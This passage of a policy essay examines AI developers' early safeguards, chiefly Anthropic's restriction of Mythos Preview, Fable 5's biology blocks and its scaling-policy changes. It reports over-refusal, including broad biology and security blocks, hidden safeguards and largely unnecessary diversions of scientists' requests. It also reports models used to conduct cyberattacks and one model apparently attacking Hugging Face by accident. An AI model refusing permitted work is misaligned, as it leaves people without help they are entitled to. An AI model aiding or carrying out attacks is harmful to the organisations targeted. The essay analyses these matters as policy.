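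The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. In April, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had said that many AI-assisted reports were really good but he was spending hours a day on them.

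Finding flaws without enough people to fix them can help attackers. A fix or public notice shows them where a flaw is, so they can attack anyone who has not yet updated. Fortune warned in April that AI might find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders would be left exposed. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the period of fast discovery and slow repair "presents new risks".

### Attacks before and after

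Criminals and spies were using AI well before Mythos Preview. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

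There is less evidence of the surge in attacks that Anthropic feared after April. One serious incident that summer, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, was an accident. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS*, reports that one of them, in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS, lets attackers get past the login and run their own code.

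Garrity concludes that the evidence doesn't support the "danger narrative". The low number suggests that most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, but successful defence would also keep the number low. It includes only attacks that someone noticed, on flaws that Anthropic had made public, while more than 30,000 findings remained private. It also doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws of their own.

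### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A more direct test came in October, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The project released fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

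By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK knew of no mass exploitation. In those first days, defenders mostly stayed ahead of attackers. They had found the flaws first, and one project could write a fix for everyone. The leak nearly lost them that advantage, and some organisations avoided harm only by making their websites less available.

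The PHP case supports giving defenders capable models, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's decision to restrict one, because the researchers used other companies' models. It also shows that the time defenders have can shrink from months to days once a particular flaw becomes known.

### Who gets to defend themselves?

Critics object that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI now choose which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies and several security firms. They could use the model to improve products that compete with those of smaller rivals. A local hospital or a small software company didn't have the model's help, though attackers might target it too.

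Restriction can also be good marketing, because news that a model is too dangerous to sell is memorable. Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. Axios notes that selective access let both companies control dangerous abilities and still make money from them while they considered going public. Schneier and Garrity both complain that Anthropic published too little for outsiders to check its claims.

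Anthropic's main reply is that a small group of software makers can protect many people who never use the model. If Microsoft fixes Windows or Mozilla fixes Firefox, a small hospital benefits as soon as it installs the update. Anthropic estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to begin with the makers of common software, but a weaker reason to include a bank. Fixes to common software also don't help a small company whose own code is full of flaws.

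Access later widened. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot direct the model themselves, so they cannot ask it for an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software. Under the October rules, independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the basic level of access to Mythos models. But those rules came six months after the large partners had begun, and about a month after Anthropic had judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities, so most small defenders missed the period when Mythos models were ahead.

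The charge that this was marketing is harder to assess, because a sincere company would have gained the same publicity. Anthropic gave up some sales by keeping the model from most customers for nine weeks. It also released a public version as soon as it could justify one, as a company with commercial motives would want to. The exploits and independently confirmed flaws are better evidence than the company's motives, and they show that the danger was real, though somewhat exaggerated.

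### Would the same approach work in biology?

Anthropic could justify restricting Mythos Preview because it had seen the model write working exploits, and it could give defenders useful work to do while access was restricted. Both are harder in biology. A direct test would be too dangerous, and a model that understands viruses does not produce a list of weaknesses that people can repair within weeks.

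In biology, as in cybersecurity, the same skill can help or harm. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it did better than specialised models despite having no particular training for the task. The company worried that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, so it had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without those restrictions.

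Vetted access may suit biology in one way, because many researchers work for institutions that a developer can check. But the consequences of a mistake could be worse. The group that got into Mythos Preview had two weeks of access and apparently harmed nobody. If a similar group had obtained a workable plan from a dangerous biology model, Anthropic could not have taken it back by closing the account. Developers would also get less feedback, because the first clear sign that a biological safeguard had failed might be an outbreak, whereas in cybersecurity they can count software fixes and exploited flaws every month.

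A developer that holds back a biology model therefore has to decide who will use the extra time, and for what. In cybersecurity, progress was limited by how much the people fixing the software could do, but Anthropic committed far more in model credits than in cash for open-source groups. In biology, comparable work would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing to detect and treat new diseases. Much of this work depends on laboratories, factories and governments that a better model cannot speed up by itself, so the work would have to begin well before the model was ready.

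## What do advocates of permissionless innovation object?

Advocates of permissionless innovation think people should be free to develop new technology by default, and society should deal with harms as they appear. They object that early safeguards burden innovators because of dangers nobody has yet seen. But most of their arguments are about what governments should forbid, so they apply less directly to a company that restricts its own product. Advocates also allow exceptions for severe and irreversible harm, which may include a biological attack.

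### The doctrine and its exceptions

The best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank. His *Permissionless Innovation* predicts that requiring inventors to seek official approval before they launch anything will lead to fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. He applies the idea to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He defines the precautionary principle as governments holding back an innovation until its creators prove that it will not cause any theoretical harm. Under permissionless innovation, governments generally allow experiments and treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty".

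Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene, as Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* explains. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard for Claude Opus 4 put that burden on the developer, so the two approaches could lead to opposite decisions about the same inconclusive test.

Thierer would keep courts and regulators, and he accepts that some technologies need strict control in advance. In the 2022 essay, he generally reserves the most extreme precautions for harms that are very likely, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or directly threatening to life and limb". In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he gives a similar list but joins the conditions with "and".

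That difference matters a great deal for biology. An engineered epidemic would be catastrophic and irreversible, so it would qualify if meeting any one condition were enough. It would not qualify if a harm had to meet every condition, because nobody has shown that such an attack is highly probable. Reason's account of Thierer's book mentions only irreversible, immediate and catastrophic consequences, not probability.

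Thierer's examples suggest the looser reading. He writes that governments must place some limits on even civilian nuclear and chemical technologies, because they "can pose grave danger if misused". Very few people who buy industrial chemicals want to poison anyone, so he cannot be requiring that misuse be likely in each case. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is a fairly close parallel. Thierer also accepts precaution for autonomous weapons and perhaps for some algorithmic profiling by the police, but he thinks the vast majority of AI systems will fail in more mundane ways.

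A developer could therefore accept most of the doctrine and still restrict help with biological weapons. It would have to show that the danger was tangible, which researchers try to do through laboratory trials. It would have a much weaker case for withholding a model out of fear that people might use it to write abusive text, a concern OpenAI had about GPT-2.

### Anticipation and resilience

Thierer draws on the work of Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Wildavsky distinguished two ways of making people safer. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, while resilience means learning and recovering from harm after it occurs.

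In an article on Econlib, Wildavsky and the software engineer Adam Wildavsky write that for anticipation to work, people must know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and whether an effective remedy exists. The Wildavskys think people often cannot know these things. Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs large reserves of wealth, knowledge, energy and organisation that people can use against problems they did not predict.

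By these conditions, Anthropic had a better case for anticipation when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview than when it restricted Opus 4:

| What people need to know | Hacking, April 2026 | Biological weapons, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | The model had written working exploits | Experts could describe the steps towards a known weapon |
| Its probability | Criminals and spies had already used AI in attacks | Unknown, and later trials left it uncertain |
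| An effective remedy | Defenders could fix flaws, though slowly | Classifiers blocked most known attacks on the safeguards |

Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better, according to the publisher's summary of his book *Searching for Safety*. A decade before that book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that people in a situation so precarious that the slightest error could lead to catastrophe "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

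In a Cato Institute review of Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman argued that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general ability to respond to emergencies. He recommended anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and suggested that the general ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This advice is least helpful for a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, because foresight is poor and society may not be able to recover from a mistake. AI developers describe their own situation this way.

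### Can anyone foresee the harms?

Thierer argues that rules made in advance will restrict things that turn out to be harmless and miss harms that nobody expected. Governments have a poor record with such rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

AI developers have also predicted harms poorly. OpenAI worried about misuse of GPT-2 but found no strong evidence of it in nine months. Much of the industry's later work on safeguards addressed deliberate misuse by customers, but OpenAI launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face by accident in 2026.

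A developer can reply that it only needs to test an existing model for a particular ability, not predict the course of a technology. Anthropic's staff saw Mythos Preview write exploits, so they did not have to forecast that it would. This reply is weaker for safeguards that a company must start years before the relevant model exists, such as secure buildings. It also does not cover harms that nobody has thought to test for, which a company can find only by monitoring its models and investigating incidents.

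Thierer adds that governments seldom correct their mistakes. He cites a 2017 survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. Companies, by contrast, change their safety frameworks often and usually weaken them, but that flexibility also lets them drop a mistaken safeguard quickly.

### Does trial and error make people safer?

Wildavsky argued that people who must know how everything will turn out cannot do anything, and that they keep their existing hazards because they never discover anything safer. Thierer makes a similar argument about engineering, where designers learn how to improve a product from the ways it fails.

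Advocates add that the resulting wealth protects people. The Wildavskys quote an estimate that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk by about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Katzman accepts that richer societies are safer on average, but doubts that each increase in wealth makes people safer. He points out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in Nevada, even though Nevada was richer.

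Trial and error works well when people survive the errors and can tell what caused them. A biological attack could kill many people, and investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped the attacker.

The argument also supports some early safeguards. Thierer quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who recommends testing technologies in laboratories, prototypes and pilot programmes, and redirecting them if the results are bad. A developer can do all of this with a hosted model but not with published weights. Someone who wants to learn from mistakes therefore has a good reason to host a powerful model before publishing its weights.

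Developers can also test safeguards by trial and error, as Anthropic did when it paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. These tests show whether a classifier can withstand an attack, but not whether the model is dangerous enough to need a classifier.

### Do worst cases crowd out benefits?

Thierer argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, they will prevent the best outcomes from ever happening. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes the same argument. It claims that precaution makes AI development slower and more expensive, discourages people from using AI, and reduces AI's social benefits.

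Thierer's main example is nuclear power, which he says precaution has all but regulated out of existence. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with him about AI, accept much of this criticism. They write that air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented.

Critics of this position reply that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. They think people who want governments to leave AI alone usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become powerful enough to matter for national security. If so, the disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, and people could make progress on it by examining capability tests as well as principles.

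The comparison with nuclear power also depends on how much a safeguard restricts. A regulator that stops a power station from opening removes all of its benefits, whereas Anthropic's redesigned classifiers would have interrupted very few conversations. But when the company released Claude Fable 5, it passed most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model. This precaution against a rare worst case affected the daily work of many scientists, so Thierer's objection applies to it much more strongly.

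### What about the risks of not acting?

Advocates object that delay can be dangerous too. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, gives examples of precautions that exchange one risk for another. If governments block nuclear power, people burn more coal and wood. If needless precautions make flying more expensive, more people drive between cities. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, Wildavsky's minimum test for such rules is that they must save more people than they kill.

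The Wildavskys apply this criticism to a version of the precautionary principle that San Francisco adopted in 2003. It bars the city from postponing protective measures merely because it lacks full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They object that this assumes the measures themselves do no harm to health.

That objection is right, and it applies to AI. A developer that counts only the attacks its safeguards prevent will miss cases like Hugging Face's, in which closed models failed to help the company during an attack.

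However, people can take precautions and still weigh the downsides. Winter and Bullock note that the European Union endorses a version of the precautionary principle that compares the costs of regulating with the costs of failing to regulate. San Francisco's version is also much milder than Thierer's definition, because it does not require inventors to prove their products harmless. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* that some policymakers present precaution as little better than luddism. Thierer's definition is open to that complaint, although he also says some risks justify precaution.

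Some defenders of precaution try to avoid weighing risks against benefits by arguing that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore not enough to justify a safeguard. A developer has to ask how a particular safeguard could both lower and raise the chances of disaster.

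### Can existing law deal with abuse?

Thierer would rather punish actual harm than restrict inventions in advance. The remedies he lists are lawsuits for damages, contract law, consumer protection and regulators' powers to recall products. These suit harms such as an injury caused by a faulty medical chatbot, where the injured person can identify the company and the company can pay.

Remedies applied after harm, such as lawsuits and recalls, are much less suited to mass murder. The threat of a lawsuit will not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and no AI company could compensate the victims of an epidemic. Regulators cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Existing law also leaves gaps. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without warning and without breaking any law.

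Other critics of heavy regulation share some of these doubts. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that laws against harmful uses can easily become onerous, and that even well-designed ones would not be enough. Software can be copied without limit, so attackers could scale up an attack until it overwhelms society's defences. Katzman thought the system of lawsuits for damages made new technologies more acceptable, but reported that Wildavsky was highly critical of it.

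A developer that expects to be punished for the misuse of its models has a reason to restrict them before anyone is hurt. Thierer's preferred remedy could therefore lead to more early safeguards, chosen by companies instead of officials.

### Private restraint and public permission

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it did not ask any official for permission or stop other companies from releasing similar models. It used the freedom that Thierer wants inventors to have, which includes the freedom not to launch a product.

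Advocates sometimes recognise this. The R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment* cites AI companies' refined safeguards and updated limits on misuse as examples of decentralised experimentation. Thierer (2023) writes in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies will be essential in heading off risks.

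A company's safeguards can still be unwise, for the reasons given about foresight and trial and error. But the company mostly bears the consequences itself, because frustrated customers can go to a rival. If several companies choose different safeguards, outsiders can also compare the results. A government that imposes one rule on everybody removes both checks.

People on both sides blur the distinction. Some critics treat a company's warnings about its own products as a campaign for regulation. Some developers present their voluntary policies as a model for legislation, which makes the critics' suspicion more reasonable. Four cases show how the objection changes:

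| Decision | Who decides | Does the objection to permission apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | One company, about its own product | No |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework in California | State legislature | Partly, because the law adds a duty but doesn't require approval |
| The American government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and approves some users of Mythos 5 | Federal government | Yes |
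| All the leading companies refuse the same kind of request | Several companies | Not strictly, but the customer may have nowhere else to go |

Anthropic hoped that governments would eventually turn practices like its own into law, and to some extent they have. Winter and Bullock write that California and New York have essentially required frontier companies to produce documents like those they already published voluntarily. These laws mainly require transparency. Unlike a licensing system, they let a company release a model that officials dislike, but they make a voluntary policy harder to abandon. Companies may also promise less if they have to publish their promises.

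Thierer's fears came closer to reality in June 2026, when the federal government imposed its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and even defenders temporarily lost access. A company that publicly calls its model dangerous makes such intervention more likely, even if it asked only for freedom to set its own safeguards.

The objection to requiring permission also becomes more serious when a few companies control a tool that people use for almost everything. In an interview with Thompson, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared AI to a single factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons. Many people would want someone to control the weapons, but it is much less obvious that the factory's owner should decide who gets a car.

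A scientist refused by every leading company is in much the same position as one forbidden by law, but she cannot vote the companies out and may have no court to appeal to. Open-weight models currently limit the companies' power because they are only a few months behind the leading models. If companies persuaded governments to restrict open-weight models too, the companies' voluntary safeguards would in practice work like a government permission requirement.

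### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Clark's essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) set off a public argument about Anthropic's motives. Clark wrote that signs of situational awareness in AI systems reflected something complex that people could neither fully explain nor predict, and called this "inherently very scary". On 14 October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting the government to make rules that favour one's own company. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

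Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer answer. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had also proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

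Many of those who took sides had a stake in the dispute. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", was a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's reply to Hoffman, ran the rival company xAI.

Sacks probably exaggerated Anthropic's influence. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53, but Thierer counted 820 AI bills pending across the United States, and one company is unlikely to have inspired most of them. The exemption also counts against the charge that SB 53 was meant to hurt startups. Amodei put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $7 billion, 14 times the cut-off.

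That does not rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic had already written a safety framework, so complying with SB 53 would cost it relatively little. A rival without one would have to write it once its annual revenue passed $500 million. Thierer has warned that AI companies are trying to use regulation as a moat around their businesses, and a rule can keep out competitors even if it exempts the smallest firms.

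In July 2026, after other companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, Amodei denied wanting to ban such models. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, according to Capital Brief. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, and said that protecting AI companies from competition "has never been my goal" (Quartz, 2026).

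Testing would burden Anthropic too, but a developer that publishes its weights might find the tests much harder to pass, because users can remove its safeguards. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's business directly. These proposals may still be good, since stopping distillation could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

Internal messages could reveal more about Anthropic's motive by showing whether staff discussed danger or competitors when they designed a proposal. It would also be informative if Anthropic supported a rule that cost it more than its rivals, or opposed a useless rule that would have hurt them. Amodei points out that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. This is some evidence of sincerity, but weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also supports export controls that would hold back Chinese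 competitors.

Outsiders can investigate whether the danger is real without knowing Anthropic's motives. The flaws that Mozilla fixed while testing Mythos Preview would have existed even if Anthropic had cared only about publicity. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim. Anthropic's warnings about hacking therefore deserve more trust than its judgements about biology, which depend more on evidence the company controls.

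### Resilience, private governance and keeping options open

Several writers reject both strict precaution and leaving AI to the market. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study how society can adapt. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how quickly AI affects society. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central.

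One of their reasons is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a single company's safeguards can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The release of GLM-5.3 five months after Mythos Preview supports this view, at least for hacking. Society would then need defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as software that people can repair quickly and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

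Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. But resilience takes time to build, just as safeguards do. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. Project Glasswing similarly found flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

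Resilience therefore also requires acting early. A hospital has to make its backups before an attack, and a country has to prepare its vaccine factories before an epidemic. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. On this view, withholding a model makes sense if someone uses the delay to strengthen society's defences.

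Ball proposes a way to set standards without a central regulator. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete, so people could compare different approaches and drop those that failed.

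Ball's proposal would keep more of the freedom to experiment that Thierer values, but developers would prefer the most lenient body, and the protection from lawsuits would weaken one of their reasons to be careful. Ball includes measures against a race to the bottom, though the scheme would depend on how well the government enforced them. He wrote the proposal before he joined OpenAI, which would be among the companies to benefit.

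Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. They recommend reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protections and more government testing of models. An abandoned American rule, which they consider a trivial burden, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Their argument resembles the one developers make about building safeguards in advance, because the necessary expertise and institutions take years to develop.

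They also favour if-then commitments, in which strict rules take effect only when a specified condition is met. This would answer some of Thierer's objections, because a company would face no new restriction until evidence of a particular danger emerged. He might reply that an agency with staff and powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that governments find it hard to change course once they have chosen a way to regulate.

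## What do early safeguards cost, and when are they worth it?

A classifier that blocks a narrow set of weapons questions now costs Anthropic very little to run. Broad restrictions on biology and security burden users much more, and a long pause in development could make a company fall behind its rivals. Whether these safeguards are worth it depends largely on how likely someone is to attempt an attack with a model's help, which nobody has measured.

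### Computing and refused requests

Sharma and colleagues reported that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's website. That is a difference of only about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough.

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy. Their first redesign replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that used about 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. This and other improvements cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. The final version, which includes a probe, uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier.

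The final version costs a fortieth of 1.5 times what the original did, or about 4% as much. If the original added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add roughly 1%, or about $9 million for the invented company. This estimate is only approximate because the two systems guarded different models.

In its shadow test, the final version flagged 0.05% of traffic, about an eighth of the original rate. Some of the flagged conversations were presumably dangerous, so the false positive rate was below 0.05%.

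A safeguard can have a low average refusal rate and still burden a few users heavily. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about biology and that all refusals occur in those conversations. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean a 5% refusal rate for conversations about biology, so a virologist might be refused every day even if most users never are.

### Biology and security work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, accepting a much higher rate of false positives. The company explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Waiting for one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

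The broad block was therefore partly a way to release the model sooner. Programmers got Fable 5 in June instead of later in the summer, but the block meant biologists had to use a weaker model for longer.

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If the new classifier still caught the dangerous requests, at least 85% of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

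The update mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as students, clinicians, and patients trying to understand a lab result. Fable 5 still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, although the company considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

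When a safeguard wrongly blocks a request, a weaker but still good model usually answers it, so the user may lose nothing on a simple question and a great deal on a hard one. Safeguards also cause smaller problems. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a sentence in a file or a search result can trigger a block. To discourage organised attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It charges separately for the replacement answer, so a biologist whose request is wrongly blocked may pay twice.

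Security workers have similar complaints. Anthropic tells them to expect high fallback rates, even though Fable 5 can help with routine security tasks. A French report, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, describes researchers whose requests for simple code analysis triggered the filters. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people rarely tell journalists about requests that worked.

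Safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. The effect on the score was small, but anyone testing Fable 5 has to account for a second model's answers. This makes it harder to collect better independent evidence about dangerous abilities, which would help developers decide which safeguards to keep.

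Hidden safeguards are worse for users than visible ones, because a user who knows about a block can rephrase the request, switch models or complain, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Fable 5 originally had safeguards against helping people develop rival language models, and Anthropic did not tell users when these took effect. After complaints, the company made the safeguards visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

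### How much vetted access helps

Developers can reduce these drawbacks by relaxing safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic had no way to do this for most biologists when it updated Fable 5 in August. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology work. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, so approved scientists may be able to get most of the help that Fable's safeguards block.

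Security workers have had vetted access for longer, but Anthropic's October test showed that basic approval leaves most hacking tasks blocked. This matters less for the many defenders who never need to write an attack, but a company that wants to test its own systems has to qualify for a higher level of approval.

Vetting works best for people whose employer a developer can easily check. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country Anthropic knows little about may find it much harder to get approved. Attackers can also steal approved accounts, so looser rules for scientists slightly weaken the protection for everyone else. To judge this trade-off, outsiders would need to know how long approval takes, how many applicants fail and how often safeguards still wrongly flag approved users' requests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published those figures.

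### The promise Anthropic dropped

The drawbacks so far fall mainly on users. A developer that stops training or releasing models until it has better safeguards also risks falling behind competitors.

Anthropic once made a public commitment, described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, although Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy.

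In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and a second list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list if other developers did not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if every one were careful, but a company that is careful alone is worse off. The danger to society depends on every developer's models. If one company paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

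Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation. It had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them, but federal action on safety had barely begun. The company considered defining its future safety levels to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The argument is sound for an expensive measure that works only if everyone adopts it. It does not apply to Anthropic's classifiers, since the company says it put its existing safeguards in place on its own and at reasonable cost. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all decline to pause because the others might not, none of them will pause, even if all would prefer to.

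One way out is to promise to be careful on condition that others are. Anthropic has adopted three such promises for "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
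| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The third promise does not depend on who is ahead and covers safeguards more generally. The table leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. The first promise may also rarely apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and leading American companies are usually only a few months apart.

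### What Anthropic still does alone

Anthropic still promises to keep safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced for Opus 4, whatever its rivals do. It must also still publish regular risk reports. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because competitors' models are dangerous too, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. The company can still go ahead under these requirements, but they make the decision harder to hide.

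Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it does not treat as binding. One was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards, and for that system to match everything its bug bounty participants could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had completed the system by 6 October 2026, nearly three months ahead of schedule.

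Anthropic has not restored the old promise in later versions of the policy. Version 3.1, from April, made it clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.4, from July, was the newest listed when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, after dozens of earlier transfers, and might extend the delay.

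Amodei called six weeks very substantial. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task a leading model can complete grows by about 30% in that time, a rough guide to what a rival might gain. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors seemed untroubled. They may have expected the company to make up the time, and the share price also reflected other things, including that week's rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

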